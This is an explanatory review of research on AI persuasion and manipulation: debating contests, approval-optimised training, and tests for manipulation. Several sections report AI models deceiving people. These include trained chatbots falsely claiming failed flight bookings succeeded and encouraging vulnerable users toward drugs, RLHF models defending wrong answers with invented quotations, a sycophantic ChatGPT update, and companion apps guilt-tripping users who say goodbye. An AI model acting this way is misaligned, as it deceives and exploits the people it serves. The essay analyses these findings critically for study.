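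This is some evidence that emotional wording weakens scrutiny, but there were no unemotional rewrites for comparison, and adding neutral words to an argument might also obscure its flaw. The dataset also had no sound arguments, so we can't tell whether people became worse at separating good arguments from bad ones or just less inclined to call an argument fallacious. In an earlier check, about one rewrite in nine had changed the faulty reasoning itself, which would lower the scores for a different reason. The researchers then dropped the style of rewriting that often did this.

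Readers often reported emotions other than the ones the models had aimed for, and for almost half the arguments they reported none. Readers who felt enjoyment identified flaws best (0.528), followed by those who felt no emotion (0.437), sadness (0.337) and fear (0.283). Enjoyment, sadness and fear were all associated with higher ratings of convincingness. Fear may well impair judgement, but missing a flaw could also make readers afraid. Someone who misses the flaw in an argument that a medicine is dangerous has more reason to be afraid than someone who spots it.

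### A contest with champion debaters

Neither experiment measured whether anyone changed their mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They told the AI models to persuade with information, so the results show how persuasive a model can be without relying mainly on emotion.

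In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Their partner was a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still won:

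| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI models led them by 4.1 points.

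The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies. Ordinarily it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters in the first experiment took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds, the difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

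These limits cut checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. This fits Hackenburg's earlier UK experiments, in which facts and evidence beat seven other strategies. But the limits also shortened everything else in the messages, including any expressions of sympathy. And the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation but tied with the restricted AI, so something other than the number of claims may have helped them persuade.

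That strength didn't obviously come from emotion. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts. But persuaders chose their own approach, and might have turned to stories when facts were failing.

People also struggled to judge claims even when the claims had no emotional wording. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. Presenting many facts quickly may therefore weaken scrutiny too, and a developer can't protect readers just by removing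 emotional language.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### How other studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies that compared models with people and found practically no difference in persuasiveness on average. The estimated difference, measured in standard deviations, was 0.02 (Hedges' g, 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, that would be half a point, far less than the AI models' 4.6-point lead over elite debaters.

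Both results can be right, because the average combines very different comparisons. It comes from 12 estimates in seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and about three quarters of the variation between the estimates seems to reflect real differences rather than chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the estimates concern GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the estimates concern single written messages, mostly under 200 words, in which a model can't use its speed or volume. The AI in the debating experiments also lost its lead when the researchers removed those advantages. Two of the estimates come from Karinshak and colleagues' vaccination experiments and measure perceived rather than actual persuasiveness.

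Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a statistical analysis, which suggested that language models do better in conversations than with single messages. This finding deserves little weight because the analysis used five factors to explain 12 results and also implied that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4.

They also observe that the human texts in these studies were typically more emotionally vivid, while the models' texts were more analytical. If vividness gave people a large advantage, one might expect their texts to have been more persuasive than the models' on average. Vividness may still have helped by making up for weaker arguments.

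One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), checked whether emotional tone explained a model's success. People answered quiz questions for money while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. They chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human with a financial incentive. After the researchers accounted for other features of the text, more positive wording was associated with more success. But Claude's wording was no more positive than people's, so positive wording can't explain its lead. The study measured only how positive or negative the words were, so it would miss a message that alternately frightens and reassures.

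Liu and colleagues found that extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" could account for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's lead. But in the debating experiments, the AI models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still won. A confident style may help in a quiz, where people want to know which answer is right, but may not be the general reason that models persuade.

### Whether people preferred the better persuader

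In the debating team's last experiment, eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, tried to persuade people by text to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do the same, with instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

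People also rated Claude, which had persuaded them to give more, above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about. They found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and said it stirred their emotions more. These ratings don't show that emotion produced the extra donations. The largest gaps, of 10 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, were for making a plan to give, building up from small commitments and learning what a donation achieves. Someone who has just decided to donate may also remember the whole conversation more warmly, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

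The canvassers may have been at a particular disadvantage with emotion because they had to type and couldn't use their voices or faces, which Cicero would have considered essential. The result therefore provides little evidence about fundraising on a doorstep.

Restricting the AI in the debating experiment also lowered most of its ratings. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people learned fell by about 12 points, and ratings of how well understood people felt fell by about 7. But people rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human, even though it persuaded less, so a developer who trained on that rating would have chosen the less persuasive version.

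Outside raters can also disagree with the person addressed. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give credit to comments that change it. Three older models, including GPT-3.5, wrote replies to these posts. In 83% of cases, crowdworkers judged a model's reply more likely to change the poster's mind than a human comment that had done so. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with phrases like the one in the paper's title, while successful human comments seldom did. Perhaps outsiders value this reassurance more than posters need it. But no poster read the models' replies, and they might have changed even more minds than the human comments did.

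### From agreeing to acting

Policy opinions may be a poor measure of emotion's effects. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models talked with 14,779 adults in the UK and encouraged them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the first experiment, prompting the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. But the information prompt was no better at getting people to sign. It raised signatures by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others.

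The second experiment tested eight strategies, including a prompt designed to stir emotion. All eight worked, and they differed by only 7.5 points. The emotional prompt produced fewer signatures than a combination of all the strategies, and at least as many as giving information about the issue, which came last.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a condition's effect on support and its effect on signing in either experiment (.05 and .18). With only 15 and 8 conditions, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the result contrasts with O'Keefe's review of 317 studies, in which the message that did better on attitudes usually also did better on behaviour. This may be because the attitude questions concerned the petition and its sponsor, while the behaviour was signing.

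Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need more arguments for it, but she may need a reason to act now instead of later, which emotion could supply. Donations may work similarly, because most people presumably already approve of helping children.

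Emotion may also suit a donation better because the feeling has to last only until the donor presses a button. In the Save the Children experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. But Claude had relied on information, so a short-lived effect isn't evidence that emotion caused it.

A direct test would use Chen and Eger's rewriting method and measure real donations. The charity could send one group the grandmother's story and another a calmer version with the same facts, then count the donations from each. An experiment that only tells a model to be emotional would not show whether the emotion, the certainty or some other change in the wording caused the effect.

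Personal decisions may depend on emotion even more than donations do, which is a reason to test manipulative assistants on financial and emotional choices as well as political ones. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother money. Her affection for him, her guilt about an old quarrel and her fear of losing her savings all bear on her decision. A model that can't change her opinion on fuel duty by appealing to her feelings might still persuade her to make the loan that way. A rater who reads only the chatbot's reply can't tell whether her guilt is a good reason to help him or a weakness that lets someone exploit her.

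## What happens when approval becomes the target

A charity that asks raters to choose between two letters may, at worst, send the weaker one. The risk grows when the charity generates a dozen drafts and sends the raters' favourite, or trains a model on their ratings. Both methods select for anything that raises the rating, including features unrelated to changing a reader's mind. The tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people aim for it is usually called Goodhart's law.

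### The best-rated of twelve drafts

Suppose a draft's rating has two parts. One depends on T, the draft's true effect on readers. The other depends on U, which covers everything else that raters respond to, such as smooth prose, flattery or an impressive figure that nobody has checked. Assume that T and U are independent and normally distributed, and measure both in standard deviations from the average draft. If the rating and the true effect correlate at .41, then

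rating = 0.41 × T + 0.91 × U

The 0.91 is the square root of 1 − 0.41², which gives the rating a standard deviation of one.

The highest of 12 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The best-rated of 12 drafts should therefore be 0.41 × 1.63 = 0.67 standard deviations above average in true effect, and 0.91 × 1.63 = 1.49 above average in everything else. The charity gets a more persuasive letter than it would by picking at random, but it gets more than twice as much of whatever else the raters liked. Both numbers grow as it rates more drafts:

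| Drafts rated | Rating of the best one | Its true effect | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.33 | 2.96 |

The figure of .41 comes from Dillard and colleagues' meta-analysis and is only an illustration, because nobody measured it between messages. If the correlation between messages is practically zero, as in O'Keefe's review, the best-rated draft will be hardly more persuasive than a random one, and choosing it will select almost entirely for U.

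In this simple model, selecting more strongly for ratings never makes the letter less persuasive. The harm depends on what U contains. Smooth prose doesn't harm the reader, but if raters like precise figures and can't check them, U includes invented figures. Real ratings can also be worse than the model assumes. What raises U may lower T, as when a long letter impresses a paid rater but bores a donor. And training can lead a model to write texts it would almost never have written before, for which the original correlation may not hold.

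### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model trains to win an audience's approval in a competitive market. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off. They used two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, and gave them three jobs:

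- writing a sales pitch from an Amazon description of an electronic product
- writing a short campaign speech from the biography of a candidate for the US Congress
- writing a social media post, aimed at getting likes, from a news article

The instructions for each job told the model to stay faithful to its source.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience of 20 people. Each simulated person read two drafts, wrote down some thoughts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. The personas came from a collection of character biographies, and El and Zou's printed examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

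In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the draft that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that draft. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought. Its penalty for each pair of drafts was

−log p(winning draft) − λ × Σ log p(thought_i)

where the sum runs over the 20 audience members and El and Zou set λ to 1. A choice between two drafts doesn't show which sentence decided it, whereas a written thought might mention the battery life or the tone.

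The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two kinds of percentage differ. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, so a gain of 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of the choices. The harms are relative increases, mostly from a low starting point. Two of the three pairs also combine results from different trained models:

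| Task | Gain over a 50% win rate (points) | Share of texts with the problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.26 (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | Deceptive marketing: 2.28% to 2.60% (Llama, text feedback) |
| Elections | 4.87 (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation: 5.70% to 6.97% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) |
| Social media | 7.51 (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation: 1.66% to 4.79% (Qwen, text feedback) |

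The sales result is weak. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so the rise of 14.0% amounts to about three more deceptive pitches. GPT-4o checked the pitches in three rounds, and the share it flagged for the untrained model ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider gap than that between the two models. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much firmer, because GPT-4o flagged about 49 posts instead of 17 and its count varied little between rounds. Text feedback made Llama's posts slightly more popular, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In the other nine combinations of model and problem, the problem became more common on average after training.

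"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found numbers or quantitative claims in a post that the source didn't contain. For example, a news article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post gave the toll as 80. The check would also flag a correct number from outside the source, and it would miss a false statement without numbers. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 20 texts for each problem and found good agreement for most problems. But when only 2% of pitches are deceptive, wrongly flagging even a few in every hundred honest pitches could account for most of the flags, and 20 texts are too few to rule that out.

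Invented numbers also can't explain most of the gain in popularity. After training, about 32 more of Qwen's 1,024 posts were flagged. Even if each of those turned a 50% chance of winning into a certain win, the win rate would rise by only about 1.6 points, and it rose by 7.5. The invented numbers look more like a by-product of a style that the audience liked, much as false claims seemed to be a by-product in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change might come from fine-tuning itself. Training another model on randomly chosen drafts would help show how much.

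The choice of audience also affects the results. El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more popular and used more deceptive marketing and populist language, which rose by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 5.7%.

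In the only test with people, 38 participants read pairs of pitches for 49 products and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% with the simulated customers. El and Zou regard this as strong evidence that the gains carry over to people. The result shows that people share some of the simulated customers' taste, but it measures only perceived persuasiveness, because nobody spent any money. A customer who is promised a silicone phone case and receives one made of another material can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise made-up claims in this way.

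### Learning which users to mislead

El and Zou's models wrote for an audience as a whole, but a chatbot that learns from its own users can adjust to each one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this in an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. This relative of preference optimisation learns from single replies marked good or bad, which suits chatbot feedback because users rarely see two replies to the same message. After each round, the researchers collected ratings of the new model's replies and trained it again.

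In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. Any user could fall for this, because users can't see what the tool returned.

Other weaknesses affect only some people. In a therapy-like setting, users described a temptation such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

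A small minority is enough because encouraging everybody would please 2 users in 100 and annoy the other 98, while a model that can tell them apart gets approval from all 100. The cues were in the users' background descriptions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to suggest that a person was either gullible and overdependent on the chatbot or independent. According to Williams and colleagues, the result also held when nothing stated that these users were gullible. A model has less opportunity to tailor its replies this way with paid raters, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

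The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful replies. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the flight-booking setting, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings and more often talked users out of making them, which is harder to notice. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard sycophancy tests, which is unsurprising for a model that behaves badly with only one user in fifty.

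All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful advice. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit such feedback where it exists, but not how many real users give it. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Convincing evaluators without being right

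In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate models' work on tasks with correct answers, so they could measure approval and accuracy separately. One model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and another wrote computer programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

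For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests available, since evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. After training, people approved more of the output in all three cases, although its accuracy barely changed:

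| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. On one question, a model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations and economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The models' incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

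Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that much of the experiment's result may come from errors in the training code. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, or word fragments, from an average of about 5,000, so the model usually couldn't have found the answer. The reward models weren't given the story at all, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

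Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-preference version with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer, and accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original pattern, and the older model or the lack of written reasoning may have contributed. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

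Wen and colleagues replied that many companies shorten texts in training to save computing power, and that people with little time can't check a long source either. The reply doesn't show that competent, ordinary training makes models mislead people. But the flawed training setup resembles a situation that matters for persuasion. Someone comparing two fundraising letters can't look at the charity's accounts, and the model writing them may not know the facts either. When neither the writer nor the judge has access to the facts, training can only make the text sound better. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and Carroll also worked on the study of simulated users.

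### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In an experiment, researchers can apply one kind of training to a model and compare it with the earlier version. A company that updates a commercial chatbot often changes several things at once, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company published an unusually detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

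OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on 25 April and began to roll it back on 28 April. It reported that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update included changes to how the model used memory, newer data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. The company's first explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison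 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on these positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no test specifically for sycophancy at the time.

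The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured users' approval. OpenAI says such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies and how much people use the model. A model that had learned to win a thumbs-up by flattery would also do well in the trial.

The case is good evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence about the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without it. The simulated experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but it is still the company's own judgement about several changes made together.

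### Companions that answer a goodbye

Even less is known about why companion chatbots behave as they do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. In three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, users said goodbye 11.5% to 23.2% of the time, and more often in long conversations. A company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions has a reason to delay users who are about to leave.

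The researchers tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a prepared farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classed a reply as manipulative if it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the farewell or described physically holding the user back. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative by this standard. The rates were 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, had none.

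These figures come from short conversations with a simulated user, and they don't establish that training on engagement caused the apps' behaviour. A company may have told its chatbots to keep people talking, or a chatbot may be imitating clingy characters from romantic fiction. On some of the apps, users write the characters themselves. Chai, the only app in the group with a published account of choosing replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, although its methods may have changed since Irvine and colleagues described them in 2023. Flourish's clean record doesn't settle the question either, because Flourish differs from the others in its purpose and business model as well as, presumably, its training.

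De Freitas and colleagues did establish that such replies keep people in a conversation. In an experiment, 1,161 Americans talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies and reported, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using an app that answered like this:

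| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| It wants to say one more thing before the user goes | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and says they can't leave | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| It is surprised that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
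| It says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies held people longer than the ordinary farewell. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time or messages, though some replies seem designed to cause guilt. Promising one more thing kept people there by making them curious. The more forceful replies made people angry, and angry people wrote back to object. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A system that counts messages as engagement would record these objections as successes.

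A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The promise raised curiosity but did not change enjoyment. All of these participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had just met, so guilt may matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

Companies have some reason to avoid begging and threats, because people who read those replies were much more inclined to stop using the app. They have less reason to avoid promising one more thing. People rated that tactic as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, but were no more likely to say they would leave the app or complain about it to others. If a company trained its chatbot to prolong conversations and watched only for complaints and cancellations, this is the tactic it would be most likely to keep.

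## How manipulation is tested for and restrained

A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from manipulating people has to decide what counts as manipulation. A companion chatbot that begs a departing user to stay is a clear case. A harder case is a letter from the eye charity. Suppose the charity writes twelve accurate letters, tests them on a panel of readers, and sends the one that makes the most people cry, which describes the grandmother on the evening before her operation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the letter is manipulative under some of their accounts and not under others.

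### Three accounts and one letter

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that it works in a way people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Donors know that a fundraising letter is trying to move them, and they can feel it happening, so the charity's letter is mostly not manipulative by this definition. But they don't know that it was chosen over eleven others because it made readers cry the most. If hiding that fact makes the letter manipulative, the charity could stop manipulating its donors by disclosing it at the foot of the page, even if they cried and gave exactly as before.

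This account neatly separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are usually open, but much of what people call manipulation is open too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the Delft philosopher Klenk repeats a case in which a daughter cancels a trip to New York after her father tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, even though his tactic is plain.

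Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it. Klenk worries that governments would then conclude that they should educate customers, which is politically easier than regulating salesmen.

In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulation by its intended effect, as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if someone dwells on a less important detail. Pity for a blind grandmother suits the situation, so the charity's letter passes this test too. It would fail if the charity hoped that donors would wrongly take her for a typical patient, or that they would be too upset to ask what an operation costs.

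Philosophers who share Noggle's approach disagree about whose ideals count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as one that looks to the influencer, on which a fundraiser who sincerely thinks the pity is fitting does not manipulate anyone. Others apply an objective standard, under which a sincere fundraiser can manipulate by mistake. Noggle's account also does not easily cover pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging may have no false belief or unsuitable emotion, only a wish for the nagging to stop. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects Noggle's view, though it grants that the view explains many standard cases and withstands the counterexamples that defeated the hidden-influence account.

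According to Klenk, someone acts manipulatively if they want a person to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons for doing so. Caring only whether such reasons exist isn't enough to avoid manipulation. If the charity would have posted the saddest letter whether or not it showed donors a reason to give, it acted manipulatively, even though this letter does contain a good reason. If it first threw out every draft that didn't explain what a donation does, and then chose the saddest of the rest, it probably didn't act manipulatively.

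In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later changed his term for this from "carelessness" to "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested lazy people rather than cunning ones. He doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents often steer small children this way. His account is very broad. A candidate who buys a good suit for a job interview seldom cares whether it shows the employer a reason to hire her, and few people would call that manipulation.

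Klenk's account is still the most useful for thinking about training. A developer who rewards a model only for making people cry has built indifference into the reward, because training will favour a letter that does this whether or not it shows readers a reason to give. But two developers could end up with the same letter, one through indifference and the other through care, and nobody could tell which by reading it. Anyone who tests a finished model therefore has to measure something else.

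### Counting tactics and measuring effects

Researchers can test for manipulation by counting the manipulative tactics a model uses or by measuring how far it changes people's beliefs and choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used both methods in nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

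About a third of the participants in each domain saw no AI. They turned over cards with arguments for one side. The others talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and the researchers had given it a hidden goal. For half of these conversations they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or make anything up. Everyone gave an opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, then had a chance to act on it:

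- In the policy experiments, people considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus as a donation.
- In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could ask to see a financial adviser and stake real bonus money on their choice.
- In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of the bonus for a trial pack.

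The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

The clearest results concern people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model. These are the shares who crossed the midpoint of the scale, calculated from the published counts:

| Domain | One-sided cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
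|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, talking with Gemini changed far more minds than the cards did. In health, it beat the cards only when it was told to use manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stiff on medical subjects, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary users.

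The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which can make differences look larger than percentages do. For example, among people who already leaned towards the fund that Gemini was promoting, 49% moved much further towards it when the model used manipulative tactics, compared with 17% of those who saw the cards. The first share is about three times the second, but the odds ratio is 4.76, because the odds are 316 to 328 in the first group and 99 to 489 in the second.

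Gemini affected actions less than opinions. In the policy experiments, about 40% signed the petition after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 34% after the cards. The rise in donations from 12% to 15% was not statistically significant. In finance, 62% staked their bonus, compared with 52%, but requests to see an adviser didn't rise significantly. Neither action in the health experiments changed significantly.

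### Whether tactics predict effects

To count tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight of them:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger or invent one
- blaming or maligning another group
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the people and institutions around them
- false promises
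- pressure to conform
- false urgency

The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

The instructions more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Signatures and donations didn't differ significantly either. In these experiments, how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how much it changed people's beliefs and choices. This comparison covers only policy, because the researchers didn't count tactics in the other two domains. In health, the instructions to manipulate did make Gemini significantly more persuasive.

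People were less likely to end up agreeing with Gemini when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions. These are correlations, and they were not corrected for the number of comparisons. Fear may put people off, or the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The counts are uncertain. On clear examples, the model that checked the replies agreed with experts about 95% of the time. On difficult cases, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time, and the raters often disagreed with the experts too. Someone reading a single reply may not know how dangerous something is, and so may not be able to tell whether a warning exaggerates the danger.

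The researchers also ran the policy conversations with another language model in the participant's place. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of these replies when instructed to and 22.3% when not, over twice the rates with people. A developer who tested only on simulated users would have ranked the two versions correctly but overestimated how often people encounter these tactics.

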